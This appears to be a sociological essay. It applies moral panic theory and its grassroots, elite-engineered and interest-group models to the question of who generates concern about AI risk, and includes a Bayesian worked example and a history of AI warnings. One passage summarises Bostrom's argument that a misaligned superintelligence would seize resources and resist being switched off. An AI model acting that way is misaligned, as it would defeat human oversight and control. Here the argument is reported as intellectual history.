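# Who Generates Concern about AI Risk: The Grassroots, Elite-Engineered and Interest-Group Models of Moral Panic

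## Moral panics and the people who start them

Sociologists call a period of intense public concern about a threat a moral panic when they judge the concern to be out of proportion to the harm the threat poses. Typical subjects are youth gangs, drugs, street crime, child abuse and violent films. Newspapers, politicians and campaigners warn of a danger, legislators often pass a law, and attention then moves elsewhere. The term came out of British sociology in the late 1960s and later spread to journalism and politics, where people mostly use it to tell others that they are overreacting.

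The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the idea of moral panic its first full treatment in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He called the people who are blamed in such an episode "folk devils". He was mainly interested in the reaction to them: who raised the alarm, how it spread, and what the authorities did about it. The same questions apply to current concern about artificial intelligence (AI).

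### The Mods and Rockers

Cohen's case began with a minor disturbance. Over Easter 1964 a crowd of young people, many of them from London, spent a cold, wet weekend in Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England. Shopkeepers were irritated by the lack of business, and rumours went round that some cafés were refusing to serve the visitors. A few groups scuffled and threw stones. Others rode up and down on motorbikes and scooters, windows were broken, some beach huts were wrecked, and one boy fired a starting pistol in the air. Police arrested 97 people and charged 24 of them, only about a tenth with offences involving violence. One charge was for obtaining sevenpence of credit by fraud to buy an ice cream. The local estimate of the damage was £513.

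On the Monday, nearly every national newspaper featured the story prominently. The *Daily Telegraph* ran the headline "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". The young people became known as Mods and Rockers, after two styles of dress and transport, although at Clacton the older rivalry between Londoners and locals had mattered more. Cohen thought the publicity helped harden the division between Mods and Rockers. Similar disturbances and coverage followed at Margate, Brighton and other resorts until 1966.

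Critcher's review of the field, *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008), identifies four sets of agents in Cohen's account, starting with the mass media. Reporters exaggerated what had happened, predicted that it would happen again, and turned neutral words ("Mod", "Clacton") into symbols of menace. A Brighton paper once put the subheading "Violence" over a report that there had been none. Cohen thought journalists were treating the events as they normally treat crime, not conspiring. The assistant editor of the *Daily Mirror* admitted within days that the affair had been "a little over-reported".

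The second set are moral entrepreneurs, a term from the sociologist Howard Becker for people who campaign to stop conduct they regard as wrong or dangerous. In the resorts these were often hoteliers and traders. A scare might bring them government help but might also frighten off paying guests. The Mayor of Margate complained about the publicity, while sixty Margate traders petitioned for new legislation.

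Police, courts and politicians formed what Cohen called the control culture. A Margate magistrate denounced the defendants as "sawdust Caesars" and imposed fines of up to £75. One sample of Margate offenders took home an average of about £11 a week. Police forces pooled their men, and the Royal Air Force flew police to the coast. The authorities also began to see ordinary rowdiness as the work of Mods and Rockers. Two days after the Margate trouble, 23 youths who had been pushing and shouting outside a London dance hall appeared in court, and the press called them a "Mod crowd".

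The public is the fourth set. In the study that founded the field, Cohen questioned people on the seafront at Brighton and, separately, a group of headmasters, employers, youth workers, councillors and others in an area he called Northview. Both groups were less alarmed than the newspapers that claimed to speak for the public. Just under half of the Northview group saw the events as a threat or a disaster. About 40 per cent said the media had exaggerated the events, another 41 per cent partly blamed publicity for them, and fewer than 5 per cent thought the coverage accurate. Cohen warned that the samples were not representative, and he asked his questions late in the episode, when the disturbances were already fading.

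Alarming headlines are poor evidence of public anxiety, which matters when tracing a fear to its source. A later British study, of the panic about street robbery in 1972 and 1973, gave a reason why the two are easily confused. As Critcher summarises it, journalists took their view of "mugging" from officials, put it into everyday language, and presented their own reaction to those officials as the voice of the public.

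### Five criteria

Cohen described a typical sequence of events rather than a set of criteria, and allowed that the sequence could break off or take another course. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's textbook *Moral Panics* (2009) defines a moral panic as a scare about a threat from folk devils, out of proportion to the actual danger. The first edition, published in 1994, set out five criteria for identifying a moral panic.

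The first is concern. People worry more than before about the behaviour of some group, and the worry shows in opinion polls, media coverage or lobbying, though these three measures may not rise together. The second is hostility towards the group, which people come to see as an enemy of respectable society. The third is consensus, meaning at least minimal agreement, across society or in a definite part of it, that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault. A claims-maker is a person or group that publicly asserts that some condition is a problem and asks for action. Sociologists call opponents who dispute such claims counter-claims-makers.

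The fourth criterion is disproportionality, which means that public concern exceeds what the objective harm warrants. The concept of a moral panic depends on this criterion. Signs of disproportionality include inflated or invented statistics and indifference to other dangers that are just as harmful. The last criterion is volatility, which means that panics flare up and die down quickly, even if the same issue returns years later.

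The American campaign about missing children in the 1980s illustrates the criteria. After a boy named Adam Walsh was abducted and murdered in Florida in 1981, his parents became prominent activists. Campaigners said that 1.5 million children vanished or were abducted each year. The federal government set up a national system for recording missing persons in 1982 and a national centre for missing and exploited children in 1984. From 1985 journalists began to attack the figures, and attention declined. The murder was real and the parents were sincere, but the campaign's figure did not hold up. Critcher, who takes the case from the sociologist Joel Best, treats it as a moral panic in all but name.

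The two approaches differ on the roles of the media and the state. Critcher finds that Cohen makes the media central to the formation of a panic, because they either start it or give those who start it the support they need. For Goode and Ben-Yehuda, the media are more of a channel through which campaigners reach the public. In Cohen's approach, police, politicians and legislators help build the panic as well as react to it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda do not deny this, but they put more weight on how well claims-makers persuade the public.

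The gap over the media has since narrowed. In their second edition, Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that they had inadvertently left a chapter on the media out of the first, and called the media perhaps the principal actor in a panic. In the introduction to his third edition, Cohen distinguished three roles for the media: they may select which events get attention, pass on the claims of others, or make the claims themselves. A newspaper that prints a campaigner's warning, for example, helps to spread a fear it did not originate. Determining which role the media played in a given case requires checking the dates and the texts.

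### Who generated the concern?

Sociologists have three rival models of who generates a surge of concern. In the grassroots model, a panic starts in widespread public anxiety, which media and politicians then express. In the elite-engineered model, an elite promotes a fear it knows is exaggerated, to divert attention or protect its position. In the interest-group model, organised groups in the middle levels of power start the panic out of material interest, sincere conviction or both.

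Even the Mods and Rockers panic is hard to assign to one of these models. In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) treats the Clacton episode as spontaneous, driven by local people and local anxieties. He contrasts it with the case of record producers who tried to provoke a panic about ecstasy at dance parties because outrage was free advertising. But Cohen's evidence does not clearly support the grassroots reading of Clacton. The hoteliers and traders had money at stake, and the press was more alarmed than the people he questioned. Nobody had surveyed opinion before the first headlines appeared, so one cannot say how much anxiety was already there.

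The three models are theories of moral panic, and anyone who calls a surge of concern a moral panic has already judged it excessive. Garland points out that the term is almost always an outsider's label, which the people concerned would reject. Sometimes the judgement is easy to defend, as in Cohen's hypothetical case of a country with about 200 fake asylum seekers a year, where talk of a "flood" is plainly out of proportion. The judgement is much harder to defend when people disagree about the size of a potential threat, since there may be no agreed figure to compare the reaction with.

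Whether people call something a moral panic also depends on their sympathies. Garland recalls that several leading scholars of moral panic declined to use the term for the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, although they granted that it fitted the model in most respects. He suspects that they found the label ethically out of place after so many deaths. Philip Jenkins set out to debunk fears about child pornography on the internet, but concluded that the public was not worried enough. Cohen insisted that a moral panic can be about something real and harmful.

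The question of origin does not need the assumption. Stephen Lawrence, a black eighteen-year-old, was murdered by white youths in London in 1993. His parents, civil liberties organisations and anti-racist groups campaigned for six years over the failure of the police to bring the suspects to trial, and they won a judicial inquiry, which found institutional racism in the police. Claims-makers did a great deal to generate that concern, and the inquiry bore them out. Cohen discusses the case as one that never became a full moral panic. One can therefore ask who raised an alarm, when and by what means, while leaving open whether they were right. (Whether the origin of a fear tells us anything about its truth is a further question, and a philosophical one.)

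### Two kinds of concern about AI

"Concern about AI" covers two things. Fear of AI catastrophe is the concern that AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. General concern about AI covers jobs, privacy, deepfakes (fabricated pictures or recordings of real people), data centres and other effects of AI in daily life. The same person may have both, but they have different histories, and an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

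People come to general concern about AI and fear of an AI catastrophe in different ways. A translator who loses work to a program, or someone who lives next to a planned data centre, has reason to worry without a campaigner's prompting. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so a person who fears one has come to that fear through an argument, a film, a news report or their own reasoning about where the technology leads. This makes the grassroots model more plausible at first for general concern, and the interest-group model more plausible at first for fear of catastrophe, but it does not prove either. Campaigners can also encourage fears about jobs, and members of the public can reach alarming conclusions on their own.

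Moral panic theory also fits concern about human extinction less well than it fits general concern about AI. Garland separates moral panics, which involve threats to a group's moral code, from fears of material hazards such as nuclear disaster or global warming. Goode and Ben-Yehuda draw a similar distinction in *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic*, and Cohen excluded the scare over "mad cow disease" because people argued about it mainly as a technical risk. Human extinction is clearly a material hazard. General concern is more mixed, since losing a job is a material harm, while anger about deepfakes is partly anger at the people who make them. Garland adds that the distinction is not always clear, because arguments about physical danger often turn into arguments about who is behaving irresponsibly.

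Large AI companies also fit the role of folk devil poorly. Cohen wrote that the enemy in a successful panic should be a soft target, with little power and preferably no access to public debate. He thought the Lawrence case fell short partly because the police could answer back. AI companies can do the same, and can issue warnings of their own. The criterion of hostility is therefore a poor guide to AI, but the three models of origin remain usable because each is a claim about who acted first and why.

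A poll that asks only whether people worry about AI does not distinguish between the two concerns. If most of those who say yes are thinking of their jobs, the result is not evidence of mass anxiety about extinction. Similarly, grants to organisations that warn of extinction may help explain why that warning is so prominent, but they would not explain why a town objects to a data centre.

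## Three models of where a panic comes from, and how to tell them apart

A grant, a poll or a run of headlines is evidence about where a fear came from only if the rival models predict different things. Goode and Ben-Yehuda set out the three models in 1994, and later writers have mostly kept their names for them. The models differ over where a panic starts and whether the people who spread the alarm believe it.

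### The grassroots model

In the grassroots model, a panic begins with anxiety that is already widespread. Victor, in *Theoretical Models of Moral Panics* (2008), explains how this could happen through displacement. People who have long lived under a social strain they cannot express directly transfer their anxiety to a group of outsiders, whom they come to see as its cause. A crime or a rumour may set off an outbreak, and newspapers, police and politicians then reflect what the public already believes. The process needs no campaign group, and in Victor's account the authorities "cannot fabricate public concern where none previously existed".

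Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe a rumour that spread through Orléans, France, in the late 1960s. According to the rumour, staff at six dress shops were drugging young women and taking them through underground tunnels to boats bound for North Africa or the Middle East, where they were forced into prostitution. The supposed kidnappers were Jewish. The story was entirely made up, the police took no action, and no mainstream organisation vouched for it. Victor classifies the episode as a grassroots panic and traces the story to centuries-old folklore about Jews who kidnap Christian children. He also reports that the rumour reached several cities and that mobs attacked Jewish-owned shops. Goode and Ben-Yehuda mention neither.

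The Orléans rumour shows that a frightening story can spread without a sponsor. It is much weaker evidence for displacement, because we would also need to know what else the people of Orléans were anxious about and whether that anxiety made them believe the story. Garland reports the criminologist Paul Rock's criticism that many studies of moral panic fail to show that the supposed background anxieties existed or contributed to the outcry. Kenneth Thompson's textbook *Moral Panics* (1998) adds that panics can occur when stress has not noticeably risen. Almost any society has some unemployment, immigration and change in family life, so an analyst who looks for a hidden cause after the event will usually find one. Surveys from before the outbreak would be better evidence of background anxiety.

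Thompson's example of the grassroots model, which he says writers often cite, is the fear of witches that led to the Salem trials in seventeenth-century Massachusetts. No elite or interest group stood to gain by stirring it up. The European witch-hunts were less simple. The criminologist Elliott Currie, whose 1968 study Victor summarises, found that widespread fear of witches gradually gave rise to an occupation of witch-finders. They used tests so ambiguous that almost everyone they accused was found guilty. Each conviction added to their authority, so they had an interest in keeping up a fear that had started among ordinary people.

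### The elite-engineered model

The elite-engineered model requires a powerful group that knowingly exaggerates a fear. In Critcher's summary of Goode and Ben-Yehuda, the elite wants to distract people from social problems that it cannot or will not solve. Victor adds that solving them would threaten the elite's economic and political interests. One of his examples is tsarist Russia, where government agents used the legend of a Jewish conspiracy to divert anger over widespread poverty, and mobs massacred Jewish villagers. He also lists the American anti-communist campaign of the 1950s, but calls that interpretation controversial.

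A panic led by powerful people fits the elite-engineered model only if those people thought the danger was invented. In the 1890s a wandering preacher named Antonio Conselheiro founded a religious settlement at Canudos, in the backlands of north-eastern Brazil. Landowners who were losing their labourers demanded that the government intervene, and so did the Catholic Church, which saw heresy. Newspapers covered Canudos daily, almost always on the front page. In October 1897 an army of 8,000 men bombarded the settlement and burned its 5,000 homes. Some of the people who called for this had money at stake, but nothing in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's account suggests that they thought the danger was invented, so the case does not fit the model.

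A case from Boise, Idaho, comes closer. On 2 November 1955 the local newspaper reported that three men had admitted sex charges in a case involving teenage boys, and the next day it demanded that the authorities "crush the monster". Investigators interviewed nearly 1,500 people, and one of the first three men served nine years of a life sentence. The journalist John Gerassi later claimed that a circle of rich businessmen and politicians had started the investigation to discredit the reformist city government, one councillor in particular, as well as a member of their own circle. Nobody ever named these targets in public. In Gerassi's account, the elite's motive was to attack rivals rather than to create a distraction. If he was right, the case also shows why sincerity is hard to assess. Ten years later the prosecutor still defended the cases as necessary to protect the family, and he may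 well have meant it. Many people who help carry out an engineered panic can believe in it, so the test is whether the few who started it believe in it, and they have the most reason to hide what they believe.

The case scholars most often discuss under this model is the British panic about mugging, which lasted 13 months in 1972 and 1973. Britain was experiencing either a new kind of street crime or a new label for an old one. Coverage peaked in March 1973, when a court gave three youths from Birmingham unusually long sentences for a vicious attack some five months earlier. The main study, *Policing the Crisis* (1978), by Stuart Hall, Critcher and three others, argues that there had been no statistical increase in street robbery. It also argues that the word "mugging" did little to describe a problem and instead evoked the image of young black men who might strike at any time with gratuitous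 violence.

They argued that the panic came when it did because Britain was in economic trouble and its government was losing what Hall, following the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, called hegemony, the ability to rule mainly by consent. Kenneth Thompson adopts Philip Jenkins's reading, in which fear of crime helped to justify police action against young, poor and black people, while barely concealed racism diverted the working class from united action. Garland credits the book with showing how the panic began a drift towards a "law and order" society.

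Scholars disagree about whether Hall and his co-authors thought anyone had planned the panic. Fillieule (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Moral panics*, attributes to them the view that panics are intentionally created to draw attention away from social and economic troubles. Thompson says only that their critics took deliberate manufacture by the ruling elite to be their main argument. Critcher describes a mechanism that does not require a plot, since everyone involved could be sincere. Journalists take their view of crime from officials and present it back to them as public opinion. They also overemphasise violence, because it makes the scale of the official response look reasonable.

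The elite-engineered model therefore has two versions. In the strict version, identifiable people spread a fear they know is exaggerated. In the looser version, officials and editors act on their ordinary beliefs and routines, and the result happens to serve those in power. The looser version is probably the fairer reading of Hall, but it is much harder to refute. Private letters showing that a home secretary was terrified of muggers, for example, would count against the strict version but not the looser one. The looser version also comes close to saying only that powerful institutions often benefit from public fear, which is true of many fears they did not start.

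In 1986 the sociologist P. A. J. Waddington raised another objection to the mugging case. He argued that the statistics did reflect an increase in street crime, and that "moral panic" was a polemical term because it had no test for whether a concern was justified. If he was right about the increase, the police may simply have been responding to it. This objection matters more for the elite-engineered model than for the others. One can ask whether public anxiety or a campaign group produced a concern without deciding whether the concern is exaggerated. But the strict version of the elite-engineered model requires that an elite knowingly exaggerated the danger, so anyone who applies it to AI has to argue about the size of the risk as well as who promoted it.

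### The interest-group model

In the interest-group model, panics start in what Goode and Ben-Yehuda call "the middle rungs of power and status". Critcher lists religious groups, professional associations, the police and protest movements as interest groups. Victor describes the panic as an unintended consequence of their campaigns. The campaigners usually believe they are serving the whole society, but success also brings their group influence, prestige and money. Rival groups tend to organise against a campaign that is winning.

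The model also explains how sincere people come to exaggerate. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, as Kenneth Thompson reports, distinguish social movements from established lobbies. Members of a movement are mostly outsiders. They have no direct access to legislators, and journalists do not automatically report what they say, so they have to compete for attention, which they do by presenting the worst cases as typical. A campaign against pornography, for example, may talk only about pornography that involves children or violence. Even if all its examples are true, they give a false impression, because such material is a small part of the total.

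Joel Best's *Threatened Children* (1990), which Critcher summarises, describes an American campaign about missing children that worked in this way. The campaigners' figure of 1.5 million children a year covered those who vanished or disappeared as well as those abducted, while the best-known case was that of Adam Walsh, whom a stranger had murdered. Best found four kinds of claims-maker: the medical professions, social activists ranging from feminists to the New Right, grassroots organisations, and local and federal agencies. In his analysis of their argument, "grounds" name the problem and describe its essence, "warrants" give the reasons for acting urgently, and "prescriptions" set out what to do. Whoever supplies all three gains what Best called "ownership" of the problem, because other people then discuss it in the owner's terms. Journalists, who found the issue new and dramatic, added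 the stories of particular children and left out most of the argument about whether the claims were right.

Best also looked at opinion polls from the mid-1980s. Concern about child safety was widespread, though people tended to think the danger affected others. Women, the least educated and the more religious were the most concerned. The public's picture of the problem matched the media's, as one would expect if the campaign had supplied it. But these polls were taken after the campaign had started, so they cannot show how worried people were before. Best thought that unstable economic conditions and family life in the 1970s had already made people receptive to such concerns. The standard example of the interest-group model therefore also fits the grassroots model to a fair extent, and the federal agencies' involvement gives the state some role as well.

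Scholars have long disputed what moves such campaigners. Joseph Gusfield's *Symbolic Crusade* (1963) explained the American temperance movement as a defence of status. Groups that had once been prominent felt threatened by immigration and other changes, and a ban on alcohol would show that their values still counted. Roy Wallis studied a British association that Mary Whitehouse founded in 1964 to protect moral standards on television. He saw no reason to doubt its members when they said that the standards they had grown up with were disappearing. Thompson, who reports both studies, warns against assuming that people who raise an alarm are cynical, and notes that principle and interest may coincide. Evidence that campaigners gain from a campaign is therefore not evidence that they are lying, and the interest-group model can apply even when they are sincere.

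### How public feeling and campaigns combine

Critcher reports that Goode and Ben-Yehuda regard elites as marginal and think the most effective panics come from grassroots feeling combined with middle-class agitation. Thompson's summary, with a slightly different emphasis, is that they favour the middle level but accept that the public and the elite deserve some attention. The two readings are compatible if public anxiety makes a panic possible and organised groups decide what it is about.

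The American panic about comic books fits this picture. In May 1940 the *Chicago Daily News* published an editorial by Sterling North, who called on parents and teachers to unite against comics full of sex and murder. By Goode and Ben-Yehuda's account, it had little initial effect. In 1948 the psychiatrist Frederic Wertham made similar claims at a convention of psychiatrists, and this time there was an outcry. Some towns burned comics in public. The Senate held hearings in 1954, and the publishers adopted a code that restricted sex and violence. By the time Wertham spoke, there were far more children, with far more pocket money, and comics had become gorier, so the public was readier to act on his claims than it had been on North's.

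Money and official backing do not guarantee public concern either. In 2000 Congress passed a law against human trafficking that authorised an initial $150 million, and campaign groups and government departments have publicised the issue ever since. Yet Goode and Ben-Yehuda found in 2009 that the public was relatively unconcerned about it. In the reference article *Moral Panic*, Sherry Thompson (2021) concludes from other sociologists' work that a panic started by an elite or interest group will fade unless ordinary people come to agree with it. A local worry, in turn, needs an organised group or an elite to bring it to the national media.

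If this is right, most successful panics will involve both public feeling and organised agitation, and we can learn little about one from finding the other. The useful evidence is about which came first and whether it would have grown without the other.

### What each model predicts

The definitions lead to different expectations on six points. The table entries are inferences from the definitions, and those for the elite-engineered model are based on its strict version, in which the promoters know they are exaggerating.

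| | Grassroots | Elite-engineered | Interest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks first | Ordinary people, through rumour, complaints or local protest | Senior officials, owners or executives, or people working for them | Activists, charities, professional bodies or mid-level agencies |
| Whether promoters believe the claim | Yes | No; they know it is exaggerated | Usually, though they may pick extreme examples |
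| Who gains | Nobody in particular at the start | The elite, which escapes blame or protects its position | The group, in members, income, influence or laws |
| Where the money comes from | Little money early on; donations follow concern | The elite's own funds, or institutions it controls, perhaps in secret | Members, donors and grants, before most people are concerned |
| Whether concern survives the sponsor's withdrawal | Yes, since it never had a sponsor | Only if the public has come to share it | In part, where it met an existing worry |
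| What the public fears | Something close to daily life or familiar from folklore | A threat that points away from the elite's own failings | The threat as the campaign defined it, with its examples and figures |

Finding out whether the promoters believe the claim is a good way to tell the strict elite-engineered model from the other two, but it doesn't help to tell the grassroots model from the interest-group model. The best evidence of what they believe is in letters, diaries and the memories of former colleagues. Public statements are much weaker evidence, because a cynical promoter would make the same ones.

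Who gains from a panic is probably the weakest evidence of where it came from, though people tend to cite it first. Garland observes that the mass media are typically both the prime movers and the prime beneficiaries of a panic, since the sensation sells papers whoever began it. Campaign groups and agencies may also gain from a fear they did not start, just as a fire brigade gets a bigger budget after a bad fire it did not light. A gain can count as evidence of origin only if the promoters could foresee it and acted to obtain it.

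The timing of a donation is better evidence of where a panic began than its size. A large donation made before the public is worried fits the interest-group model, and could also fit the elite-engineered model if the elite works through intermediaries. The same donation made five years after polls show a rise in concern is consistent with the grassroots model, because donors can respond to public concern.

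Dated records can mislead about who spoke first, because organisations leave press releases, minutes and accounts, while rumours leave almost nothing until a journalist or sociologist writes them down. A search of the archives will therefore tend to find an organisation at the beginning of any panic, even one that had been spreading by word of mouth for months.

A sponsor's withdrawal is the closest thing to an experiment. If a donor stops paying and public concern stays the same, the donor was not sustaining that concern, though the donor may still have started it. Researchers have to measure the concern itself, because institutions can outlast it. Attention to missing children declined from 1985, but the national centre that the campaign had won in 1984 continued. Goode and Ben-Yehuda expect this, since they regard new laws and agencies as a normal legacy of a panic.

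What the public fears can be the most informative of the six, provided that pollsters ask open questions. If people repeat a campaign's own statistic, or describe a danger that only its material describes, they probably got it from the campaign. If they fear something the campaign never mentions, the campaign cannot be the direct source. Displaced fears are harder to trace, because the stated fear stands for another one that only independent evidence could reveal.

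### A worked example

Several weak clues can add up to a strong one, and Bayes' rule gives a way of adding them. One begins with a prior probability for each hypothesis, which is how likely it seemed before the evidence came in. For each observation one then estimates a likelihood, which is the chance of seeing that observation if the hypothesis is true. The updated, or posterior, probability of a hypothesis is its prior multiplied by its likelihoods, divided by the sum of the same products for all the hypotheses:

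P(H | F, S) = P(H) × P(F | H) × P(S | H) ÷ the sum of these products over all hypotheses

H is a hypothesis about who started the panic, and F and S are two observations. All the numbers that follow are invented to show the method.

Suppose a historian finds that the people who raised an alarm received substantial outside funding before the public was concerned. The historian judges the chance of finding such funding to be 0.1 if the panic was grassroots, 0.3 if an elite engineered it and 0.6 if an interest group started it. The historian then finds private letters in which the promoters express the same fear as in public, and judges the chance of finding such letters to be 0.5 under the grassroots and interest-group models and 0.1 under the elite-engineered model. The chance is only 0.5 under the first two models because plenty of sincere promoters leave no letters. It is above zero under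 the elite-engineered model because the letters may come from a spokesman whom the elite had persuaded.

If each model starts with a probability of one third, the funding evidence alone changes the probabilities to 0.10 for the grassroots model, 0.30 for the elite-engineered model and 0.60 for the interest-group model. Adding the letters lowers the elite-engineered model to about 0.08. The letters don't help distinguish the other two, so the interest-group model remains six times as probable as the grassroots model, at about 0.79 compared with about 0.13.

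This result depends on which hypotheses are included. Fear of a technical danger may also come from specialists who conclude, from their reading of the evidence, that the danger is real. None of the three models includes this possibility. Suppose we add specialist judgement as a fourth hypothesis and give each hypothesis a prior of one quarter. Suppose also that specialist judgement has a likelihood of 0.6 for early funding, since worried researchers apply for grants and persuade some donors, and 0.6 for the letters.

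| Hypothesis | Early funding | Private sincerity | Product | Posterior, three hypotheses | Posterior, four hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grassroots | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Elite-engineered | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Interest group | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Specialist judgement | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | – | 0.49 |

Specialist judgement has a probability of about 0.49, and the interest-group model falls from 0.79 to 0.41 without any new evidence. The earlier figure was high only because the comparison left out specialist judgement, the strongest competitor. The funding does not help to choose between the two, since both make it equally likely. The letters are only slightly more likely under specialist judgement, by a ratio of 0.6 to 0.5.

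The order of the top two is also easily reversed. If the historian had initially thought specialist judgement half as likely as each of the other models, the interest-group model would have come first again, with 0.54 against 0.32. To separate the two, the historian needs an observation that is much more likely under one than the other, such as the promoters having published the same warning years before anyone offered them money. If that has a probability of 0.7 under specialist judgement and 0.2 under the interest-group model, then with equal priors it raises the odds in favour of specialist judgement from 1.2:1 to 4.2:1, a larger shift than the funding and the letters produce together.

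The boundary between these hypotheses is blurry in practice. Wertham was a specialist of a kind, a psychiatrist who worked with young offenders. He was also a campaigner who wrote a popular polemic, toured the country and became a media favourite. His expertise did not make him right about comics. The hypothesis that a fear came from specialist judgement does not imply that the fear is justified, because specialists can be mistaken.

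Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the observations are independent under each hypothesis. For example, if an interest group started the panic, learning about the funding must not change the chance of finding sincere letters. This could easily be false. Money may attract people willing to exaggerate for pay, or donors may deliberately choose true believers. Suppose that, among interest groups with early funding, the chance of finding sincere letters is 0.3 instead of 0.5. The interest-group model then gets 0.69 when three hypotheses are compared, and only 0.29 when four are.

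A more common mistake is to count one fact twice. If the historian lists a foundation's grant and a newspaper article about the grant as separate observations, and gives both the likelihoods for early funding, the probability of the interest-group model rises from 0.79 to 0.93 in the three-model comparison, although the historian has learned nothing new. Anyone who studies a well-documented movement runs this risk, because a single large donor may appear in dozens of reports that all rely on the same accounts.

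### When a panic has several origins

Bayes' rule in this form also requires that exactly one hypothesis on the list is true. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's verdict implies that this assumption will often be wrong. If public anxiety and a campaign were both necessary, a posterior of 0.79 for the interest-group model expresses 79 per cent confidence in the false claim that the campaign alone was the origin. It does not measure the campaign's share in producing the concern.

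Scholars who know a case well still assign it to different models. Between 1907 and 1914 many Americans believed that criminal syndicates were kidnapping young women and forcing them into prostitution. Victor attributes this "white slavery" scare to interest groups campaigning against prostitution, namely fundamentalist Protestants and the women's suffrage movement. Goode and Ben-Yehuda emphasise newspapers, hostility to Chinese immigrants and competition for jobs. The two accounts give different causes, and there is no obvious reason why both sets could not have operated. Victor also divides the fear of satanic cults in the 1980s and early 1990s between two models. He classes more than sixty local rumour-panics in the United States as grassroots, and follows Jenkins in attributing similar British scares to child-protection organisations, Protestant fundamentalists and feminist groups.

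One remedy is to add mixed hypotheses to the list. Suppose we add the hypothesis that campaigners amplified a warning specialists had already given, with likelihoods of 0.7 for early funding and 0.5 for the letters. With five equal priors, specialist judgement gets a probability of 0.33, the mixture 0.32 and the interest-group model 0.28. This result reflects the uncertainty better than 0.79 did, but it does little to separate the three leading hypotheses, and many other mixtures are possible.

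It usually helps more to divide the history into steps and study each one separately. In the missing-children case, a murder and two bereaved parents drew attention to the danger. Campaigners supplied the figure of 1.5 million, journalists spread it, and Congress passed two laws. Unease about the economy and the family may explain why so many people were ready to listen. Each step has its own dates and documents. A grant to a campaign group would be good evidence of who publicised the figure but no evidence of why parents believed it.

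## Researchers and writers as the first to warn about AI

Mathematicians began to warn in the 1950s that machines might escape human control. There were then no AI companies and no charities devoted to the subject. A small circle of writers and philosophers took up the warning around 2000, and large numbers of AI researchers publicly endorsed it only in 2023.

### Warnings before 2023

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He compared this with *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, so the idea had appeared in fiction before specialists raised it. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he called the danger remote but close enough to cause anxiety.

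Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a more specific reason for worry in the journal *Science* in 1960. If a machine acts too fast for its operators to intervene, it will carry out the purpose they gave it, even if they wanted something else.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His article begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one soon, but in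 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". By then Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, had taken up the argument, telling a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and end the human era.

None of these four started a campaign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer aged 20, set up the first organisation in 2000, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), with money from two internet entrepreneurs. Its original aim was to build a superintelligence, a machine that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. Over the next few years, Yudkowsky came to believe that such a machine would be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that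 problem. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, finds that later writers took their framing from Yudkowsky's 2001 work, in which a superintelligence is either hostile or friendly, depending on its programming.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005, brought the argument to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal, and that most goals are easier to achieve if the machine has more resources and nobody switches it off. A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would therefore tend to take resources and resist control, even without malice towards people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which Bostrom notes that human beings are themselves made of useful atoms.

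Some future heads of AI companies encountered these ideas early. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long strategy discussion with Yudkowsky in October 2013. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that a machine might wipe us out while pursuing some other goal, and he co-founded OpenAI later that year.

### The two letters of 2023

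On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published what became known as the pause letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The request applied only to the largest developers. More than 50,000 people signed in under two months, including Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and had just registered a new AI company. Yudkowsky did not sign, but according to the blog post *On the FLI Open Letter*, he thought the letter was a step in the right direction and was glad that others were signing.

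The signatures are a poor measure of how many signatories thought AI might destroy humanity. For a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, ranging from retired academics to chief executives. *Why They're Worried* reports that a large majority of them did not expect the apocalyptic scenario and that almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole text.

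The signatories interviewed wanted AI development to slow down and thought a public statement would help. Some hoped to give companies an excuse for caution, since any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, job losses, concentrated power and environmental damage. The sample is small, and people with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. Still, the interviews show that the organisers, who did fear extinction, had gathered a coalition that mostly worried about other things. The institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication, so the first signatures also resulted from organised recruitment.

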